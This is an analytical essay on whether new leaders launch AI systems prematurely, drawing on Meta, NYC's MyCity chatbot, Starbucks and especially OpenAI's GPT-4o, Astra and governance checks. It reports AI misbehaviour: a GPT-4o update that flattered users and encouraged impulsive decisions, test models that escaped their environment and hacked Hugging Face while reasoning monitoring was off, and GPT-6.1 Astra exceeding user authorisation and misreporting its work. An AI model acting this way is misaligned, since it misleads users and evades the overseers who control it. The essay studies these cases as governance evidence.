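Zuckerberg may have changed his mind because the technology fell short, but this is uncertain. The Next Web says that Meta dropped the most aggressive part of the plan for this reason, but the same article says that Reuters could not establish why. Employees were in open revolt by May, and some investors were asking what Meta had to show for its spending on AI. Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had not improved as fast as he had expected, but people who had several reasons for a decision often give the most respectable one afterwards. Meta says it was exploring scenarios and never assumed it would carry out all of them.

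Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes, and the company was reporting record revenue, so he had little to fear from a board. Gergely suspects he feared a small, fast competitor, as Facebook had once been to Myspace. If so, the pressure came from Zuckerberg's own beliefs about where AI was heading, and neither succession nor career concerns would explain it.

### Why leaders keep failing projects alive

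Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing project because one chose it. Barry Staw, an American psychologist, demonstrated it with an experiment in his 1976 paper *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*. Business students read about a company and gave research money to one of its two divisions. They then learned how that division had done and divided another $20 million between the two. Students whose chosen division had done badly gave it about $13 million on average, while students who read that a previous manager had made the same bad choice gave it only about $9 million.

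The second group was in the position of a new chief executive who inherits a disappointing AI system. The experiment used students and imaginary money, but *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) found a similar pattern at 132 Californian banks over nine years. When senior managers left, banks set aside more money for loan losses and wrote off more bad loans. The old managers had apparently been slow to admit that borrowers they had approved would not repay.

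A change of manager seems to stop escalation, and the early closures of weak business units under new chief executives support this. But a new manager may also write off too much. Writing off a loan that might still recover does the new manager little harm, because the loss counts against the predecessor and any later recovery looks like the new manager's achievement. A new leader could similarly cancel an AI system with a fault that six weeks' work would fix.

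Some leaders reverse their own decisions rather than escalate, as Siemiatkowski, Comyn, Zuckerberg and Niccol at Starbucks all did. Backing down was easy for Comyn, who had a tribunal case against him and only 45 jobs at stake. Zuckerberg and Siemiatkowski founded their companies, so they could admit a mistake with less risk to their jobs than a hired manager. These leaders may be exceptions, though, because reversals make the news and decisions to quietly keep a poor system running do not.

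### Two projects that new leaders ended

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024 The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found that the chatbot told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and told landlords they could refuse tenants with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city. Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the errors but kept the chatbot online.

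Zohran Mamdani replaced Adams on 1 January 2026 and said that month that he would shut the chatbot down, calling it functionally unusable. The evidence against it had been public for 22 months, so his decision followed a change of mayor rather than new evidence. This is a strong example of a successor breaking escalation, though Mamdani had other motives too. He presented the closure as a saving of around half a million dollars, a tiny sum in a budget of more than $100 billion. Ending an AI project can also send a signal, as launching one can, and this closure marked a break with an unpopular predecessor.

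The MyCity chatbot launched early in Adams's tenure, 21 months after he took office, and was withdrawn early in another leader's tenure.

Microsoft's Copilot for Xbox is a weaker example. Microsoft began testing this AI assistant for players in 2025, when Phil Spencer had run Xbox for more than a decade. Asha Sharma, who came from Microsoft's AI division, succeeded him in February 2026. In May she said Microsoft would wind down the assistant on phones, where it was still in beta, and stop developing it for consoles, where it had never launched. Because the assistant was never fully released, the decision is little evidence about premature deployment, but it does show that a leader with a background in AI may cut an AI product within months of arriving.

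New leaders don't always stop what they inherit, as Khosrowshahi's decision to keep Uber's self-driving unit shows.

### How many failures should fall under new leaders by chance?

By Spencer Stuart's counts, at most 22% of the companies in its index had a leader in early tenure at the end of 2025. The true share is slightly lower because some companies change leaders twice in two years. If new leaders are no hastier than others, they should account for about 22% of premature launches.

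If a new leader is *r* times as likely as an established one to launch a system too early, new leaders account for 0.22*r* / (0.22*r* + 0.78) of premature launches. The table also gives about how many premature launches researchers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

| How likely a new leader is to launch too early | Share of premature launches under new leaders | Cases needed |
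|---|---|---|
| As likely as an established leader | 22% | Does not apply |
| One and a half times as likely | 30% | 240 |
| Twice as likely | 36% | 75 |
| Three times as likely | 46% | 30 |

With ten cases, chance alone would often put four under new leaders, or none. Thirty well-documented cases could be enough to detect a threefold difference, but detecting the smaller effects that succession research usually finds would take hundreds.

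The 22% also applies only to large American companies in about 2025. It falls when turnover falls, as it did in 2026, and it may be higher in troubled industries. It can be much higher in politics. The first two years are half the tenure of a mayor who serves a single four-year term, so early-tenure launches like MyCity should be common even if new mayors are no more impatient than longer-serving ones.

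### Why a list of famous reversals cannot settle it

Journalists choose which failures to report, and a recent change of leader makes a better story. Suppose there are 1,000 premature launches, 220 of them under new leaders. If the press reports 10% of those and 5% of the rest, it will report 22 cases under new leaders and 39 under established ones. New leaders would then account for 36% of the published cases, the same share as if they had made twice as many premature launches and the press had reported all launches at the same rate. The press could also over-report failures under long-serving leaders, since founders such as Zuckerberg attract attention whatever they do.

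Lists of companies that changed direction on AI also mix different kinds of cases. The American Bazaar names Ford, Commonwealth Bank and IBM, but only Commonwealth Bank clearly reversed job cuts that it had based on AI. Ford kept its AI and hired people to improve it. IBM planned to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States, but its AI was successfully handling most routine personnel requests.

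Many failures stay hidden. In one survey that The American Bazaar cites, 55% of business leaders who had laid off staff because of AI later thought it a mistake. In another that it cites, only 32% of American hiring managers who had eliminated a job mainly because of AI later hired for the same or a similar one. The surveys covered different groups, and the firms behind them, Orgvue and Robert Half, sell workforce planning and recruitment. Still, the gap is some evidence that employers can regret a decision and never reverse it. If escalation is common, those employers will tend to be ones that have kept the same leader, so a list of reversals will underrepresent long-serving leaders.

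The choice of launch date also affects which leader a project is attributed to. McDonald's acquired its voice technology before Kempczinski took over, announced the test in his second year, and ended it in his fifth. Depending on the date used, a researcher could attribute the same system to his predecessor, to a new leader, or to an established one. Researchers need the date when someone approved use at the scale in question, which companies rarely publish.

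### The data that could

A useful dataset would start from launches, not failures, and would include every AI system of a certain size at a fixed group of companies, whether or not anyone ever heard of it again. For each system, researchers would need to record:

- when the first pilot began, when someone approved wider use, and when that use started;
- who led the organisation on each of those dates, how long they had been in post, and whether they came from outside;
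- what the tests had shown by the approval date, as judged by reviewers who don't know how the launch turned out or who was in charge;
- how keen the board was on AI before it appointed the leader;
- when staff first noticed serious problems, and who decided to repair, keep or withdraw the system.

Researchers could then test separately whether companies launch more AI systems after a succession than similar companies that kept their leaders, and whether a larger share of those launches is premature. A list of reversals cannot separate the two, because new leaders who launched twice as many systems with the same care would produce twice as many failures without being reckless. The dates of the first problems would also show whether successors withdraw faulty systems sooner than the leaders who launched them.

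A large enough sample is feasible. If 1,500 companies each launched two sizeable systems over five years and 10% of those launches were premature, there would be 300 premature launches, enough to detect a difference if new leaders were one and a half times as likely to launch too early. The obstacle is that companies would have to show outsiders their internal test results, probably under a promise of anonymity.

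American federal agencies might be an easier place to start, because they publish inventories of their AI systems and the dates of their leadership changes are public. Elections also set the timing of many of those changes, so an agency's eagerness for AI seldom determines when its leader leaves, though it may influence whom the president appoints next.

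## Do leadership changes at AI companies speed up model releases?

In spring 2024, less than six months after most of its directors had left, OpenAI compressed safety testing of a major model into one week. No public evidence shows that the change of directors caused this. In summer 2026 the company lost many other senior people, including its head of safety, and over the same weeks it slowed its most advanced work. Leadership changes have had no consistent effect even within one company, and competition alone can explain fast releases.

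### When the model is the product

Starbucks could retire its stock-counting app and go on selling coffee, but a company that builds AI models depends on them for income, so every week of extra testing postpones revenue. The resources that precautions use are also easy to measure, while the accidents they prevent don't appear in any budget. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its most capable models for dangerous behaviour adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs.

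A single launch can also reach many people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that affected one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people in a week.

A company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it within about a day. By Gans's reasoning about reversible adoption, this justifies a faster launch than a hospital or a carmaker could defend. That justification doesn't apply when people can download a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, postponed such a model indefinitely for more safety tests. He explained that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back". OpenAI released the model in August 2025.

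### A new board and the same chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Greg Brockman, a co-founder and the company's president, quit in protest, and within five days Altman was set to return, according to Fortune (2023). Hundreds of employees had signed a letter demanding his return. Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to join the new one (Fortune, 2023). In March 2024 Altman regained his board seat and three new directors joined, according to Reuters' *Sam Altman will return to OpenAI's board with three new directors* (2024). The company also adopted new governance rules and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy.

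Altman had run OpenAI for years and was away for less than a week, so he did not have a reputation to build, as a new chief executive would. The new people were on the board that supervised him. If the change sped up releases, the most likely reason is that he faced weaker opposition afterwards. That explanation is closer to Pan and colleagues' finding that investments get worse as a chief executive gains control of the board than to any theory about new leaders.

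Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's old board had been holding back launches. The new board's chair, Bret Taylor, said that the directors who dismissed Altman had not been worried about product safety or security and that the cause was "simply a breakdown in trust" (OODA Loop, 2024). Taylor was summarising a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI said had interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. But OpenAI published only a summary of the review, and Taylor had helped to choose the firm.

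Two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024). Their statement doesn't mention a particular product. If the oversight they meant included decisions about launches, their removal could have affected later releases even if no launch had caused the dispute. But OpenAI released both ChatGPT and GPT-4 under the old board, so that board doesn't seem to have slowed releases much.

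### One week of tests for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, in May 2024. That July, the Washington Post reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush through new tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, to meet a date set by the company's leaders. Employees received invitations to a launch party before the tests began.

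The testers did all this work in one week, despite complaints from colleagues. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its approach. A group of internal safety advisers, who were supposed to study the results and recommend changes, were warned that they would have little time.

The same person also gave reasons to think the haste did less harm than it seems. The team had rehearsed for weeks to be ready to start as soon as the model arrived, and it had scheduled human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. A week was enough to finish the tests. In April, the team had also agreed with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and other leaders that if the tests found something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that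 the team had already tested. A spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners and said it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work.

The fallback matters a good deal because it let OpenAI keep its date without releasing a model that failed. But it protected the public only from problems that people would notice in a week, and the advisers' short deadline made it easier to miss something. Many employees expected GPT-4o to pass and were dismayed mainly by how the company treated the process. The case is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI hurried the decision, but only weak evidence that the model wasn't ready.

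Outsiders could not check GPT-4o's safety results when it launched. Under OpenAI's rule, the company could deploy a model only if the model's risk score, after safeguards, was "medium" or lower. OpenAI published the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the safety report containing that rule and GPT-4o's scores, on 8 August, almost three months after the launch.

Inexperience may explain part of the time pressure. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework, the policy behind these tests, in December 2023, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). GPT-4o was the first major model tested under it, so nobody could have known from experience how long the tests would take. The date also makes it harder to argue that the new board loosened the rules, since the company introduced a more formal test within weeks of Altman's return. It had announced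 the team that would run the tests a month before his dismissal.

### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users an updated version of GPT-4o. It was clearly more sycophantic than the version it replaced, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. It validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In response, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

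OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a launch decision by the company that made it. Most of the checks had pointed towards launching:

| Check before launch | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | Favoured launch |
| Safety tests, mostly for harm by malicious users | No problem mentioned | Did not block launch |
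| Trial with a small share of users | Users seemed to like the update | Favoured launch, and settled the matter |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Overruled |
| Test for sycophancy | None existed in the launch process | None |

The trial with users had a flaw that more data could not fix. People often like flattery, so trials based on which answer users prefer tend to favour a flattering model. Suppose users choose the updated model's more flattering answer in 55% of comparisons. After 100,000 comparisons, the margin of error is about 0.3 percentage points, so the update would appear clearly better, and a million comparisons would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

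The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. The trial therefore measured how much users liked a model that was being trained to please them. The expert testers were the only independent check, and managers set their doubts aside because the numbers looked good, a decision OpenAI later described as "the wrong call".

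The launch was probably premature for a product of that size. Under OpenAI's own guidelines, its models should not be sycophantic, yet the company released the update to everyone without testing for sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". The testers' warning looks clearer in hindsight than it was, since some were more worried about changes in tone and style, and nobody had explicitly reported sycophancy during hands-on testing.

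After the withdrawal, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its pre-launch checks and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also promised to block launches over behaviour such as deception, unreliability and false statements, even when the trial with users looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a tester's judgement. Previously, it had used tests of deception and false statements more to track progress than to stop a launch. The company also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers and said it would announce even minor updates, along with their known limitations.

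### Did the change of board cause either release?

Neither the Washington Post nor OpenAI attributes these decisions to the change of directors. The Post reports that OpenAI's leaders set the date for GPT-4o, and the leaders it names, Altman and Murati, were both already running the company before November 2023. In its account of the flattering update, OpenAI mentions neither the board nor a deadline. A company explaining its own mistake might well leave out pressure from the top, but this update came seventeen months after Altman's return and was fairly routine. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year, or about one every ten weeks.

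The departures of safety staff might seem to connect the two events. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, voted to dismiss Altman, then changed his mind, and stayed away from the company after Altman returned. He and Jan Leike led a team working on the long-term dangers of AI. Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then reassigned the team's members. By that September, only three of the eleven founders remained, one of them on sabbatical, according to Fortune (2024).

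Most of these people left too late for their departures to explain the week of tests. Leike resigned days after the launch, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", so the haste may have led him to resign. Sutskever's absence is a more likely cause because it began six months earlier, but there is no account of a test he would have insisted on.

William Saunders, a research engineer, described a longer pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet launch dates. He resigned in February 2024, three months after the board changed and three months before GPT-4o came out. Some of what he saw may have happened after the board changed, but a pattern takes time to notice, so this one probably began under the old directors.

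Board minutes would be evidence of an effect if they showed that the old board had delayed a comparable model, or that the new board approved a release date the old one would have refused. A record of how long OpenAI tested each model before and after November 2023 would also be evidence, if compared with the same figures for its competitors. If testing times had shrunk at every company, a change of directors at one of them would be very unlikely to be the reason.

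### OpenAI's departures in 2026

The summer of 2026 offers a better test, because far more people left and OpenAI's next decisions are well documented. In July, reports said that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) reported that an executive in charge of both research and safety would take over the role. This could give safety more influence over research, or it could make one person responsible for both advancing research and stopping it.

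By mid-August, Altman's deputy, Fidji Simo, had also left or announced that she was leaving, as had the former chief operating officer, the chief revenue officer, the head of ethics and the chief futurist. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) describes OpenAI changing its leadership before an expected IPO. Brockman, who had taken a larger role, hoped OpenAI would overtake its rival Anthropic in sales to businesses. One source called the departures an overdue removal of underperforming leaders, though Simo had left after taking medical leave.

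Here were new managers, fewer senior safety staff, a competitor to catch and investors to impress. Anyone who believed that leadership change causes hasty launches would have predicted one. OpenAI slowed down instead:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| July | Stopped some uses of its models in research after models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
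| 7 August | Paused work on a new model, Astra, wherever it did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned training run on hold |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | Announced that it would not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

The first delay of Astra followed tests rather than leadership departures. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that the model had a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is the top level in OpenAI's framework, which required the company to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. The White House does not seem to have ordered the delay, since an official said the company had volunteered it, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

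Departures may even have encouraged caution. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left without a pause. A company that has just lost several safety leaders may have to slow down to keep its remaining staff if they can easily find work elsewhere. At Uber, by contrast, employees hurried because they feared for their jobs.

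The delay was short, however. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after first raising the alarm, and two days after confirming in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the critical level. Axios reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that the company gave the model to a limited group of organisations first and kept the strongest cyber abilities for trusted testers. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. Four weeks may have been enough, because engineers had been working on the safeguards throughout, but the length of a pause is weak evidence of whether a model is ready.

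### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's September decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest counterexample. The company announced it on the eve of its annual developer conference, when a company might be tempted to launch something. Saachi Jain, by then the head of safety systems, said that the model improved on its predecessor in some ways. *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety concerns* (Sunil, 2026) reports that it fell short on staying within what users had authorised and on telling them accurately what work it had done.

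These are behavioural faults, like the flattery of April 2025, after which OpenAI promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch. The new decision suggests that the promise changed how the company works, even though several people responsible for safety had since left. A rule that stays in force after the people who wrote it leave protects against turnover better than a cautious executive who might resign.

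OpenAI also had selfish reasons to wait. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month, so holding back a slightly better version was a much smaller sacrifice than delaying the original would have been. The announcement also came during a push within the industry to slow the development of more autonomous systems, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), when holding back a model can help a company's image as much as releasing one. Jain gave no scores, so outsiders can't tell how far the model missed its target or whether OpenAI would have held back a more valuable one for the same faults.

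### Apple: late first, new leaders afterwards

Apple is an example of how the pace of AI work can lead to leadership change, rather than the other way around. In June 2024 the company presented a more personal version of Siri, its voice assistant, and in March 2025 it said the new features would take longer than expected. Later that month Bloomberg reported that Apple had taken Siri away from John Giannandrea, its head of AI, and given it to Mike Rockwell, who had led development of the Vision Pro headset. In December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire.

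The project was already late when Rockwell took over, so a release under him would be weak evidence that he hurried it. Companies tend to replace the heads of overdue projects, and an overdue project may already be close to completion. Suppose a product needs 30 months of work, the company promised it after 18, and directors replace the manager after 24. The successor will launch it six months later without speeding up the work, but will look four times as fast as the predecessor, who spent 24 months without a launch.

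Apple announced the features too early, but it then accepted the embarrassment of a missed promise rather than release a system it considered unfinished.

### Competition as a rival explanation

AI companies also release models quickly without leadership changes. Google, whose leadership team was stable, released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, or about one every 12 days. At that rate, almost any resignation would fall within two weeks or so of a new model. A release soon after a leadership change is therefore very weak evidence that the change affected the schedule, unless the company's pace of releases has also changed.

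Competition gives every leader a reason to hurry, however long they have been in the job. Suppose a company can release a model now with an 80% chance that it works well, or test it for another month to raise the chance to 95%. A model that works is worth 100 if the company releases first and 50 if a rival does, while a model that fails is worth −100. With no rival, the expected value of releasing now is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 and that of waiting is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 90, so the company should wait.

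If a rival is certain to release within the month, waiting is worth only 0.95 × 50 − 0.05 × 100 = 42.5, and the company should release now. Releasing now becomes the better choice once the chance of a rival release passes about 63%. If two companies each expect the other to release, both will release at 80%, even though both would prefer that neither had.

Waiting becomes the better choice again when failure is damaging enough. If a failed model means a loss of 300, releasing now is worth 20 and waiting is worth 32.5, even if a rival is certain to come first. This fits OpenAI's behaviour in 2026 fairly well. It slowed down for a model that might break into well-protected computer systems, whereas in 2025 it had launched a chatbot update because users liked it, when the worst foreseeable result was an embarrassing withdrawal.

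OpenAI also slowed down without waiting for its main rival to do the same. Days before OpenAI announced its training pause, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Competitive pressure is therefore strong, but companies can resist it. The pressure continued during the pause, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced model updates in the week GPT-6 Astra came out.

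Falling behind competitors may lead a company both to replace its managers and to release its next model sooner. To isolate the effect of new leadership, researchers could compare companies that were equally far behind, with and without a change of leaders, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models.

### Does a stock listing add pressure?

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for expected stock listings in August 2026. A listing gives a company a reason to show investors a strong product and growing sales before it prices its shares. If OpenAI also chose executives it thought better suited to a public company, the listing could be a common cause of the turnover and faster releases.

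Li found that companies talk more about AI before share offerings. Such talk would help an AI developer less, because investors can try its models and compare them with a rival's on the same day. An AI developer therefore has more reason to launch an actual product and make sure it works.

A planned stock market listing also increases how much a company's owners could lose from an accident. Suppose a company expects to be worth $500 billion when it lists, and a serious accident in the months before would cut that by 10%. A release that raises the risk of such an accident by five percentage points has an expected cost of $2.5 billion in lost value alone. The risk would still be worth taking for the owners if the release raised the company's value by 1%, or $5 billion, but not if it raised it by 0.25%, or $1.25 billion. Major new models may add enough value to justify the risk while minor updates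 do not, which would fit OpenAI's decision to release GPT-6 Astra and hold back GPT-6.1.

These figures are invented, and nobody outside the company knows whether its executives reasoned this way. But OpenAI's pauses show that a company can still delay while preparing for a listing. Freedman expected the length of such efforts to depend on market pressures and on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended.

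Securities filings are the best place to look for stronger evidence, because American rules require companies that sell shares to the public to disclose how they pay their top executives. A bonus tied to release dates, or to revenue in the quarters around the listing, would give executives a direct reason to launch early. Shares they could not sell for several years would discourage early launches, because the executives would still have money at stake when a model's faults came to light.

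## Which checks can hold back a launch that is not ready?

Few checks on AI launches give anyone the power to stop one. Some internal checks do, if the people who run them have real authority. Most of the American rules instead require a company to describe its precautions or tell investors the truth about its products. The strongest evidence for internal checks comes from banking. Banks with stronger and more independent risk management had smaller extreme losses, although other differences between the banks may explain part of the link.

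### Release gates with criteria fixed in advance

A release gate is a point at which a system must meet criteria set in advance before it can launch. Before testing starts, the organisation writes down what it will measure, the pass mark and who will judge the results. Someone outside the project team then compares the results with the pass mark, and wider use begins only if the system passes. The pass mark is set first because people who have already seen the results can choose a standard that the system happens to meet.

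Gates mainly ease pressure from the board. A chief executive who has promised an AI system by June can delay it without seeming to break that promise if the system fails a test that the directors approved in January.

Medicine offers some evidence that fixing criteria early changes conclusions. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments for heart and circulatory disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a benefit on the main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 found a benefit. Existing treatments had also improved, which made a further benefit harder to find, so registration probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

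OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra failed a check of this kind in September 2026. Saachi Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to the Associated Press. But OpenAI did not publish the bar, so outsiders can't tell whether the company set it before or after seeing the results.

Vague criteria also cause trouble, because a check that depends on something that can't be measured definitively invites disputes after a launch. Fortune (2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI broke California law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own safety framework. OpenAI denies this. It says it has no definitive way to measure how long a model can work on its own, so it relied on substitute tests and the judgement of internal experts. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents don't look ambiguous.

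A new leader can weaken a gate by lowering the pass mark after the results are in, or by calling a launch a pilot to exempt it. Keeping a record of the old and new marks and requiring the board to approve any change makes this harder. These safeguards help much less if the board wants the launch as much as the leader does.

### Staged rollout with a rollback trigger

In a staged rollout, an organisation gives the system to a small share of users, measures its performance for a set time and then moves to a larger share. It also sets a rollback trigger, a result that returns users to the old method without a new decision by the leader.

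Staging eases the pressure to send a signal, because a leader can announce the first stage and still hold back the rest. It also limits the damage from a failure, as it did with the chatbot in Los Angeles schools. The trigger addresses a leader's reluctance to admit a mistake.

The trigger is only as reliable as the measurement behind it, as OpenAI's trial of its flattering update showed. A new leader can also make the trigger useless by removing the fallback, for example by dismissing the staff who know the old process.

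### What would have justified the Starbucks rollout

Starbucks had plenty of stores where it could test its stock-counting app, but it published no error rate that could have justified the full rollout.

The most useful measurement would have been how often a count would lead to a wrong order. A trained checker would recount a shelf soon after the app counted it, and on other days would do the same after the store's usual hand count. Missing one bottle out of twenty may not change an order, but counting five cartons of oat milk as ten probably would.

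Starbucks would have needed to test the app in about 300 randomly chosen stores. If one store in 100 has a fridge, shelf or network that makes the app fail, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such store, compared with 5% for a sample of five. If the gap between the app's error rate and the hand-count error rate varies from store to store with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 300 stores would also give a margin of error of about 1.1 points on the average gap, small enough to show whether the app is clearly better or worse.

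A reasonable gate could have looked like this, with invented pass marks:

| What to measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Errors that would change an order | Fewer than with hand counts, by more than the margin of error | The app has to beat the method it replaces |
| The same errors, for products less than six weeks old | No more than with hand counts | A good average can hide a failure on new products |
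| Counts that staff could finish | At least 98% | Some stores have poor Wi-Fi |
| Staff time, including moving stock | No more than with hand counts | The app should not create extra work |
| Length of test | 12 weeks, including a change of menu | The app needed retraining for new products |

The test should measure staff time because the app required stores to rearrange their storage areas, as shift supervisor Carl Addison told Fortune (2026). It should also score new products separately, because an app that counted 95 familiar products correctly and missed all five new ones would still be 95% accurate.

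If the app had passed, Starbucks could have expanded it to perhaps 1,500 stores and then to all of them, with monthly checks in a changing sample of stores. If errors rose above the hand-count rate two months in a row, stores would have gone back to hand counting. That fallback was available, since Starbucks told staff in the memo retiring the app to count milk and drink ingredients the way they already counted other stock, according to The Next Web's *Starbucks pulls its AI inventory tool nine months in*.

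Checking each method once a week for an hour would take 7,200 hours over the 12 weeks, or about $216,000 at $30 an hour. Delay could cost far more. Suppose a working app would earn each store an extra $10 a day and a faulty one would lose it $10 a day. Holding back the other 11,000 stores for 12 weeks would cost about $9 million if the app worked. Skipping the test would cost about $25 million if the app was faulty, since it stayed in use for about 230 days after the rollout. A perfectly accurate test would be worth the delay if the chance of failure was above about 27%. Starbucks could have avoided most of the delay by running these checks during the years it was already testing.

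### Independent risk officers: evidence from American banks

A chief risk officer examines a company's risks separately from the people who profit from taking them. The officer reviews a proposal, reports to a committee of the board and can object before the company commits. This addresses the risk that a leader, whether new or long established, will gain quickly from a decision that harms the organisation later.

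Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested whether such officers make a difference at 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of each bank's risk management from six facts. Four concern the risk officer: whether the bank has one, whether that person is an executive, whether they are among the five best paid, and how their pay compares with the chief executive's. The other two are whether the board's risk committee includes an independent director with experience in finance, and whether the committee meets more often than average.

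Ellul and Yerramilli compared the index with the bank's "tail risk" a year later, meaning the average fall in its share price on the worst 5% of trading days. Tail risk averaged 4.7% from 1995 to 2010. A bank whose index was one standard deviation higher had 5.4% less tail risk than other banks, or a fall of about 4.4%. When they compared each bank with itself over time, the difference was 13.2%, which would reduce the fall to about 4.1%.

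Banks with stronger risk management before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans, higher profits and about 10.6% less tail risk in 2007 and 2008. Their shares did better in those two years but not in normal years. Investors did not visibly reward caution until something went wrong, which gives a leader who may leave before then little incentive to be cautious.

Cautious banks may choose both lower risks and stronger risk officers. To allow for this, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's index from how much similar-sized banks had strengthened theirs between 1998 and 2000. The link with lower tail risk remained, but they still say that the two explanations are very hard to separate. It is also unclear how the risk officers would have helped. Banks with a higher index seemed at first to hold fewer risky mortgage securities, but the difference was no longer significant when bank size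 was controlled for more fully. Neither the officer's relative pay nor the quality of the committee explained the results on its own.

A change of chief executive was not significantly linked to a bank's tail risk the following year, so the study does not support the idea that new leaders are reckless. If anything, banks with long-serving chief executives had weaker risk management.

The index also shows that a leader could keep this check but weaken it by leaving the risk officer off the executive team, cutting the officer's pay, or letting the committee meet less often. Every bank in the sample had a risk officer by 2008, but in 2009 fewer than half had one among their five best-paid executives. An AI company could easily create the same title, but the title alone might have no effect.

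### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has a board committee that can stop a launch. It mainly counters pressure from investors and the wish to impress them. According to The Decoder, managers brief the committee on safety tests before major releases, and at first it could delay a release together with the full board. Fortune (2025) reports that Altman left the committee in 2024, which seemed to make it more independent.

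The committee's formal powers became clearer in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured into a company controlled by a nonprofit. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), from the Delaware Department of Justice, lists the conditions the state's attorney general set for not opposing the change. Under these conditions, the committee stays part of the nonprofit and reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models. It can demand safety measures or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. Its chair, Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but cannot be a board member. In safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

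In November 2025 Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever held up a model. In May 2026 he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice and that its requests for more data had caused other delays. He said that nobody had resisted, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring. This is good evidence that the committee uses its power, but without the models' names or the lengths of the delays, outsiders can't judge whether it stopped anything dangerous. The Associated Press attributes the GPT-6.1 Astra delay to concerns among OpenAI's researchers and does not mention the committee.

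A check at release can also come too late. OpenAI's models were still being tested when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that the tests did not need to stop, and OpenAI's monitoring of the models' reasoning was not running. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about the earlier problems. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

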